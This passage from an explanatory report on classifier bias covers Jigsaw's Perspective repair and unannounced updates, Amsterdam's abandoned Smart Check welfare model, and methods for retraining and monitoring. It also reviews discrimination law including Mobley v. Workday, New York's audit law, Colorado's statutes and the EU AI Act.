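They also compared error rates. For each version they chose the threshold at which the false positive and false negative rates on ordinary comments were equal. They then calculated the false positive rate for each identity term *t* in the artificial sentences, and added up the distances from the overall rate:

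summed gap = Σ |FPR − FPR_*t*|, over all terms *t*

### What the repair achieved

The results were:

| Measure | Original data | Random additions | Chosen additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC, artificial sentences | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |
| Summed gap, false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Summed gap, false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
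| Summed gap, pinned AUC | 6.37 | 6.84 | 4.07 |

The summed gap in false positive rates fell by 29%, while the random additions increased it slightly. This is good evidence that the reduction came from the choice of passages. AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001.

The gap can also shrink through levelling down, which here would mean wrongly flagging more sentences about the other groups. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the repaired classifier had a higher AUC on the artificial sentences, meaning that it separated toxic from harmless sentences better.

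The summed gap of 74.13 is probably the total over all ten runs, because a single classifier's total over 51 terms cannot exceed 51. In that case, the average term's false positive rate differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the repair and about 10 points after it.

A lot of bias remained after the repair, and Dixon and colleagues acknowledge that performance was still uneven across terms. The same list of 51 terms guided both the repair and the test, so neither covered words missing from the list. Dixon and colleagues hoped that later methods would depend less on single words, since words like "black" and "white" have many uses unrelated to race. The repair also did not address dialect bias, which may come from the labels.

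### A procedure for retraining

Operators of other classifiers should also change one thing at a time, because otherwise they can't tell which change worked. Google's researchers, for example, could credit most of their improvement to a better model only because they had measured its effect separately from the fairness penalty's.

If the repair adds data, the control model should get the same amount of other data. If the repair corrects labels, a suitable control is the old model retrained on the old labels with the same software as the repaired model. Libraries and settings change over the years, and those changes can make a new version differ from the old one even when the labels are the same.

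Each version then needs several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in training. Suppose the gap in false positive rates varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. Two single runs will typically differ by 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 points by chance, so chance could easily explain a fall of 3 points. With ten runs of each version, the typical chance difference between the averages is 2 × √(2/10) ≈ 0.9 points, and a fall of 3 points is convincing.

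The operator has to test the particular model it intends to release, because users get that one model and not an average of ten. If it picks the best of the ten, it should use a separate set of examples for the final measurement, because the winner's result on the set used for picking is partly luck.

#### Old failures and untouched groups

A regression test checks whether a change has brought back an old fault or broken something that worked. The operator of a classifier can save the input from every confirmed complaint, along with variations of it and the acceptable outputs, and test each new version on them. The portrait tagged as "dog" belongs in this collection, as do other portraits of the same woman. None of these inputs should go into the training data, because the model could memorise them without getting better at classifying other inputs.

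The test also has to cover groups that the repair did not target. An efficient way is to run the old and new models on the same inputs and look at the cases where they disagree. If they disagree on 2,000 of 100,000 comments, any difference in their error counts must come from those 2,000. People can label a random sample of them, without seeing which model gave which answer, and sort the results by group. Suppose the new model corrected 1,300 mistakes and made 700 new ones. It is better overall, but if 500 of the new mistakes affect a single small group, the repair has shifted the discrimination to that group.

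#### Releasing in stages

A new model can pass all these tests and still fail on real inputs, so it is safer to release it gradually:

1. Run the new model alongside the old one on live inputs, without acting on its output.
2. Let it decide for a small, randomly chosen share of cases, with people checking the decisions that could do harm.
3. Extend it to everyone once the error rates for each group have stayed within limits set beforehand.

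The random choice in step 2 leaves a comparison group that the old process still handles. Without that group, the operator couldn't tell whether a change in error rates came from the new model or from a change in who is applying or commenting. The operator should also keep the old version ready, and leave emergency measures such as a blocked label in place until step 3 is complete.

### Perspective after the repair

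Jigsaw disclosed the fault in its classifier and later ran a public competition on it, which Hartmann and colleagues call rare among commercial providers. But a 2025 test found that commercial moderation services, including Jigsaw's Perspective, still often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech.

By then, Perspective covered 18 languages, and a repair for English words does not automatically help in the others. Hartmann and colleagues cite one study in which German text got higher toxicity scores than comparable text in other languages, and another in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

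Jigsaw also retrained the model without telling most of its users. It had good reason to update the model, since slurs and coded language change. But it kept no public list of changes, and websites could not stay on a particular version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group, but said it could not announce all of them there.

Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), whose experiment Hartmann and colleagues describe, measured the effect. They used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a well-known benchmark.

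These numbers don't show whether the model got better. The update removed many false positives if most of the 10,000 prompts were harmless, but created many misses if most were abusive. Finding out which happened would require human labels for the prompts whose classification changed, and Jigsaw's users would have needed the same comparison with every update. A site that kept its threshold at 0.8 throughout may have started publishing comments it used to hold back, without anyone at the site deciding to.

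The poor documentation that kept outsiders from explaining Perspective's biases also made some simpler faults hard to notice. For example, Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, so an insult after that point had no effect on the score. The documentation did not mention this limit.

Perspective is due to close on December 31, 2026. Jigsaw says it is closing the service because demand for a separate tool of this kind has fallen and it wants to work on other problems. It is not offering users direct help moving to another service.

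A website that replaces Perspective with another classifier needs to test the replacement as it would a retrained model, because the replacement may have some of the same problems. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on data that Jigsaw released for its competitions, and its documentation warns of bias against vulnerable minorities. OpenAI may also change the model behind its moderation service without changing the model's name.

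Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets so that researchers can still study it after the closure. A website can likewise save Perspective's scores for its own test comments before the end of the year. These scores can help show what will change, but human labels should be the standard for judging the replacement.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

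Jigsaw tested its repair on sentences, while the city of Amsterdam tested one on welfare applicants and found that it did not hold. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated the Amsterdam project with the city's cooperation. The main accounts are Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) and Lighthouse Reports' technical analysis, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

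Smart Check was a classifier that picked out applications for investigation. An investigator can demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors. It estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

The model used 15 features, such as a person's assets and earlier benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. More than half of these cases had the label "worth investigating", although caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were partly a matter of interpretation.

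#### Choosing a measure

The city tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, and had experts check its flags without any consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Caseworkers were also biased, but they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

These comparisons use the city's own measure, the number of wrongly flagged people divided by *everyone* in the group. Lighthouse Reports calculated several others for the original model:

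| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of flagged people | 39.6% | 33.3% |

On the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were 1.3 times as likely as Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. On the usual false positive rate, shown in the third row, they were 1.7 times as likely. The city chose its measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, which is a sensible aim. But an honest applicant has more reason to care about the false positive rate, which is the risk of being flagged for people who did nothing wrong.

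#### Reweighting the past cases

To repair the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. A common way of doing this is in *AI Fairness 360* (2018), a free software toolkit. It gives each combination of group and label the weight that makes the label equally common in every group:

weight = (size of the group × overall share with the label) / (number in the group with the label)

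Suppose there are 1,000 past cases, 600 from people with a Western nationality and 400 from others, and 53% of all cases were worth investigating:

| Past cases | Actual number | Number if shares were equal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, worth investigating | 270 | 318 | 1.18 |
| Western, not worth investigating | 330 | 282 | 0.85 |
| Non-Western, worth investigating | 260 | 212 | 0.82 |
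| Non-Western, not worth investigating | 140 | 188 | 1.34 |

Amsterdam adjusted its four weights in the same directions, though it may have used a different formula. The method balances the training data by construction, but it does not guarantee that the trained model will treat new applicants equally.

The reweighting seemed to work at first. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrong flags, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the repair covered only nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and that this gap was wider after the reweighting. The city had not checked for this, though testing the groups that the repair did not cover would have revealed it before the pilot.

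#### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. According to Lighthouse Reports, the bias came back in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with errors.

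The city's own evaluation was more favourable. According to a summary on the city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the analysis of bias was inconclusive.

The two accounts of bias can both be correct, because the measured bias can reverse while a test of the difference remains inconclusive. Suppose half the applications came from women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, which is 22% more. The z-test described earlier then gives a *z* of 1.4, so the difference could be chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, the city would have needed about 3,200 applications from each sex, four times as many as it had. If the real rates were higher, the same 22% gap would be stronger evidence of a difference.

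The disagreement about performance is harder to settle. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which left nothing to compare it with. According to the Pulitzer Center's article, a human reviewed the same applications. If there was no comparison group, each side had to compare the pilot with an earlier period, and the result would depend on the period chosen. Lighthouse Reports also relied on totals calculated by the city, which could not fully reproduce its own earlier results.

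Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The reweighting may have overcorrected. The people applying in 2023 may also have differed from those in the earlier data. Or the caseworkers who decided which flags were wrong may have judged the groups differently, in which case some of the measured bias came from them. The model probably flagged too many people because it learned from data where half the cases were worth investigating, and so gave ordinary applicants scores that were too high. A higher threshold could have fixed that, but it might not have fixed the bias.

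#### Abandonment

The alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project in November 2023, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

In March 2022, an advisory council that included welfare recipients had already told the city to stop, arguing that the model intruded on everyone's privacy to find a small number of irregular applications. The city responded by removing some features, such as age, but went ahead. Hans de Zwart, an outside adviser, warned that reweighting by nationality would not protect groups defined by more than one trait, such as migrant women. He also argued that the city had not shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk.

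After the pilot, Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, pointed out that going back to them was also a decision. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

### Monitoring after release

*Researchworthiness*, the Algorithm Register's official public entry on Smart Check, promised close monitoring of the model's quality and fairness during the pilot and afterwards. The city noticed the problem through monitoring. Most classifiers stay in use for much longer than a few months, so their operators need a routine for monitoring them.

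The easiest check is to send the same test inputs to the classifier every week. If the classifier normally gives identical answers to identical inputs, a single changed score means someone has changed the model or the software around it. A website using Perspective could have detected the unannounced updates this way, then measured its error rates again and adjusted its threshold.

Tests on fixed inputs cannot show whether what people write or who applies has changed. To detect such changes, the operator has to track how often the classifier flags cases from each group, and have people label a fresh random sample of real cases. The sample has to include cases the classifier did not flag, which investigators in a system like Smart Check seldom see.

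The sample does not have to be huge. To estimate a false positive rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the operator needs

*n* = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

harmless cases from each group. A small site might need several months to collect that many for a minority, and should say so in its reports instead of treating the lack of data as a lack of bias.

Frequent testing produces false alarms. If the groups' true rates are equal, an operator who tests for a disparity every week at the usual 5% level still has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). If staff get used to ignoring alarms, they will ignore a real one. Dividing the 5% by 52 gives a stricter limit of about 0.1% for each weekly test, which keeps the chance of any false alarm in a year below 5%. The stricter limit makes small disparities harder to detect, so it makes sense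 to also test all the data together once or twice a year.

Monitoring should also cover the data for the next retraining. If a site trains on its moderators' decisions, and the moderators read only what the old classifier flagged, the new data will contain many toxic comments with identity terms but few harmless ones, the same imbalance Dixon and colleagues had to correct. Before every retraining, the operator can check for this in a few minutes by counting how often each term appears in toxic comments and in all comments.

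### When to give up

Some classifiers are not worth repairing again. The operator should write down the conditions for abandoning a classifier before the results come in, because once they do, it will already have spent money on the repair and its staff will want to continue.

Amsterdam did have a condition, but it was a poor one. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not rule out unintended discrimination with certainty. Testing cannot give certainty, so any classifier or caseworker would fail this condition. A usable condition specifies a measure, a limit and an amount of data. For example, the city could have required that after 6,400 applications no group's false positive rate be more than 1.25 times another's, with a margin of error narrow enough to make the result meaningful.

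The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted to test for about 12 more months. At the pilot's pace, that would probably have brought in several thousand more applications, perhaps enough to settle whether women really were worse off. But each wrong flag in those months would have put a real person through an investigation. The city could have avoided that by going back to tests without consequences, which would have required more expert checks and more money.

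Stopping was still reasonable, mainly because the pilot had not clearly shown a benefit. If a classifier is no better than the process it replaces, even a modest risk of discrimination is enough reason to drop it. A classifier that finds many more errors than caseworkers do, or spares many people an investigation, would justify more attempts at repair.

An operator should also give up on repairing the classifier if a degrading output keeps coming back after retraining and the app cannot block it, or if every version that meets the limits for one group breaks them for another. The same applies if nobody can supply a label that both the affected people and the operator accept as a fair description of what the classifier detects.

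Amsterdam could monitor its caseworkers in the same way. Experts could recheck a random sample of their decisions, including applications the caseworkers had not flagged, and compare the error rates by sex and nationality.

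## What the law requires of providers and users

Whether a disparity in a classifier is illegal depends largely on what the classifier decides. Discrimination law mostly covers jobs, loans, housing and public services, and applies much less to photo tags and deleted comments.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law has two theories of discrimination. In disparate treatment, an employer intentionally treats people differently because of their race, sex or age. Disparate impact is an unequal effect that the employer cannot justify, whatever it intended. EU law makes a roughly similar distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

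The EEOC sued the online tutoring company iTutorGroup for disparate treatment in 2022, alleging that it had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The company settled for $365,000.

Disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power*, a 1971 Supreme Court case about a power company that required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. The requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company had no evidence that they predicted good work. The court ruled against it without finding any intent to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on job discrimination, now sets out three steps:

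1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer has to show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less disparity, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

The screening tool from earlier recommended 40% of group A and 28% of group B for job 1. The applicant can use the impact ratio of 0.70 and the *z* of 2.5 as evidence at step 1. At step 2, the employer needs evidence that the people the tool recommends do the job better. If a retrained version predicted performance equally well and recommended 38% of group A and 35% of group B, an employer that refused to switch could lose at step 3.

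A classifier can easily break this rule without anyone intending it, because it can learn proxies for race and sex during training. Deleting race from the inputs is a partial defence to a claim of disparate treatment but does not rebut a claim of disparate impact.

Employers can justify a disparity more easily under the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, which protects people aged 40 and over. They can do so by showing that they relied on a reasonable factor other than age.

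### The federal retreat

In April 2025, President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC also deleted its guidance on measuring adverse impact in hiring software. That September, it told its staff to close complaints that rested only on disparate impact.

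An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so disparate impact is still illegal under Title VII and applicants can still sue. But a rejected applicant sees only one decision, and without an agency to demand the records of everyone who applied, the applicant has to find a lawyer willing to fight for them. Losing the agency's help therefore matters in AI cases, even though the EEOC had never brought its own lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026).

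### The case against Workday

The most closely watched private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in California in 2023. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and got none. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggested to him that no human had read it.

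In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), Workday argued that laws about employers did not cover it because it was a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin agreed that it was not an employment agency. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and she held that Workday could be an agent if its customers had given its software the job of rejecting applicants. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) quotes her reasoning that companies could otherwise escape liability by giving hiring decisions to someone else, or to AI.

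Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination because Mobley had not alleged facts showing that Workday intended employers to use its tools to discriminate, but let the disparate-impact claims proceed. In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* let other applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim. Workday had objected that the group might number hundreds of millions, but Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to leave people uninformed.

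#### The 2026 rulings

Workday next argued that the age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this on March 6, 2026. HR Dive (2026) notes that the federal appeals courts for the 7th and 11th Circuits have read the law the same way as Workday, so the answer currently depends on where an applicant sues. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal the point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

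On June 22, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that under this law Workday answers for its own conduct as an agent, whether or not its customers are liable.

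The same ruling let an applicant who has asthma and has survived cancer sue over disability. Lin had dismissed her claim in March for lack of detail, and Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, had doubted that screening software could detect such illnesses. The amended complaint alleged that medical leave and gaps in employment can be proxies for them. That is plausible, but she still has to prove that Workday's tools use these proxies.

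#### Workday's defence

Workday says that its customers make the hiring decisions. "Our technology looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits," a spokesperson told HR Dive. This is a reasonable answer to a charge of intentional discrimination, but it does not rule out disparate impact, because qualifications can be proxies for protected traits. Mobley's résumé, for example, gave 1995 as the year he graduated, which suggests his age.

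The company's latest arguments are about evidence. On November 10, 2026, it asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse the applicants permission to sue as a class over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the filings:

- Workday says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined.
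- Two different companies built the three disputed features, and each customer decides whether to turn them on.
- The applicants' own expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday contained no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.
- Applicants reported the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

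The third argument is a serious problem for the applicants, who have to prove both a disparity and its cause. The fourth is weaker than it looks, because people join a lawsuit like this after employers reject them, so their accounts will be full of rejections whether or not the software was involved. A useful comparison would need the results of everyone who applied, including those who got interviews.

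The second argument makes it harder to combine good statistics with a large lawsuit. The pymetrics records showed why auditors should test each job separately, but Workday can use the same reasoning to argue that each job needs its own trial. Lin held in 2025 that the effect of the recommendation system was a common question, but she was applying a lenient early standard and will now examine the evidence more strictly.

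The hearing is set for March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, lets employers use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for discrimination within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

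The audit reports impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. It need not cover age or disability, so it would not have helped with most of the claims against Workday. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though the published figure might help an applicant sue under Title VII.

Critics object that the city's guidance pools results across jobs. A pooled audit can miss disparities like those in 82 of the positions that pymetrics screened, so an employer can comply with the city's law while breaking the federal one. Publishing the ratios and number of applicants for each job would reveal such disparities in all but the jobs with the fewest applicants.

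Enforcement has also been weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller's auditors reviewed 32 companies that the city had already checked and found at least 17 possible cases of non-compliance, where the city had found one.

### Colorado and other states

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems in areas such as hiring, lending and health care, and to assess those systems' effects. The AI company xAI sued to stop it in April 2026, and the federal government joined the suit. On May 14, weeks before the law was due to take effect, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that has neither duty, as Morrison Foerster (2026) explains.

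The new law, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about jobs, housing, loans and similar matters, and expressly excludes content moderation. A company that uses such software must:

- tell people that it is doing so;
- explain the software's role within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone;
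- let that person correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, ask for a human review;
- keep records for at least three years.

The reviewer must have the power to change the decision, must look at the underlying evidence and must not simply accept the software's output. These requirements are stricter than many review procedures in use, including those for the police face searches in which some officers relied too much on the software's matches. The developer must tell customers about updates likely to affect the results, which Jigsaw often failed to do with Perspective.

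The new law doesn't require companies to test for disparities. But Colorado's older discrimination laws still apply, and under the new law a court divides liability between developer and user according to their fault. A contract that makes one of them pay for the other's discrimination is void, so a vendor can't use its terms of service to pass the whole risk to its customers.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general held a hearing on draft rules on October 26, at which the US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least another year (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that enforcement is suspended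 because of xAI's suit, but on November 20 *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave January 1 as the starting date.

Other states have kept or added rules. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim since October 2026. Since October 2025, California has required employers to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years, and it treats testing for bias as relevant to their defence. Employers that operate nationally therefore gain little from the federal retreat.

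### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems themselves as well as the decisions people make with them. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include those for hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and much police work. Ordinary photo taggers and comment filters are not classed as high-risk. Under the Act, a system's provider is the company that develops it or sells it under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses it.

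Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires providers to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must also look for biases likely to lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to reduce them. This goes further than US law, which mostly regulates the results. Article 10 does not require equal error rates or any other statistical criterion, so a provider still has to choose one and defend the choice.

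If a provider has reason to think its system breaks these rules, Article 20 requires it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system immediately and to tell the deployers. Discrimination can also count as a "serious incident" if it breaches EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report such an incident to the authorities within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner if the breach is widespread. A deployer that discovers a serious incident must tell the provider immediately.

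The provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the cause. An engineer who tries to comply with the law by retraining the model on the day of the complaint and deleting the old version could therefore break it.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the EU has reportedly postponed them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. EU discrimination and data protection law already applies to these classifiers.

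### Repairs that need group data

Measuring a disparity requires knowing which group each person belongs to, as do most methods of reducing it. But laws against discrimination often restrict the use of this information.

Setting a separate threshold for each group worked well in experiments on tabular data, but since 1991 Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores or use different cut-offs on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. An American employer that lowered one group's threshold to remove a disparity would risk replacing a disparate-impact problem with a disparate-treatment one.

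Changing the model before anyone applies is safer. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had thrown out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was illegal discrimination, since the city had no strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the court said that before giving a test, employers may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair chance.

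By that reasoning, an employer could use group data to find mislabelled examples, compare candidate models or choose better features, and then apply one model and one threshold to everyone. It is less clear whether the employer could use a fairness penalty during training. The finished model treats people with the same features alike, but its developer deliberately changed its weights because of race or sex. *Ricci* did not concern trained models and does not settle whether this is lawful.

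Outside mortgage lending, US rules generally forbid lenders to ask for an applicant's race or sex. A bank that wants to check a non-mortgage loan model for discrimination may therefore have to guess applicants' race from their names and addresses, which introduces errors.

In the EU, data protection law generally forbids using data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation, though not on sex or age. Article 10 of the AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias in high-risk systems. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and must restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias. The exception suits an audit or a fairness penalty, but not group thresholds, because these require each person's group at every decision.

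### Whether disparate-impact rules distort accurate models

The federal government argued that Colorado's 2024 law forced companies to discriminate. The Justice Department objected that companies would have to prevent even unintentional disparities. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the department argued in its complaint that liability based on "statistics alone" pushes developers to design their models around demographics. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* describes the related claim that designing models this way distorts their outputs.

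The worry has some basis, because a tool that makes no mistakes can still show adverse impact. Suppose 50% of group A's applicants and 38% of group B's would do a job well, and a tool recommends exactly those people. The impact ratio is 0.76, which is below 0.8, so with enough applicants the tool shows adverse impact. To reach 0.8, the employer would have to recommend unsuitable people from group B or reject suitable people from group A. Under Title VII, the employer could defend the tool at step 2, but a lawsuit is expensive, and a cautious employer may prefer to change its recommendations to reach 0.8.

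Defenders of disparate-impact rules can reply that real tools are not perfect, and that a disparity is often the first sign of a mistake. For example, when researchers changed the hospital software to predict illnesses instead of costs, they reduced the disparity and made the ranking a better guide to need. A rule based only on intent would have given the hospital no legal reason to check for the disparity.

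They can also point out that a statistical disparity alone isn't illegal. Title VII allows a disparity that the employer can justify, and Colorado's 2024 law defined algorithmic discrimination as *unlawful* treatment or impact. Colorado replaced that law before it took effect, so the government's argument remains largely untested.

The government has a good argument against any rule that sets a fixed ratio and allows no justification. The argument is much weaker against a rule that lets the employer justify the disparity, provided that courts require evidence from outside the training labels, such as how well the people hired did the job. An employer that can show only that its model agrees with its past hiring decisions has not shown that the model is accurate, so it cannot complain that the law would distort the model.
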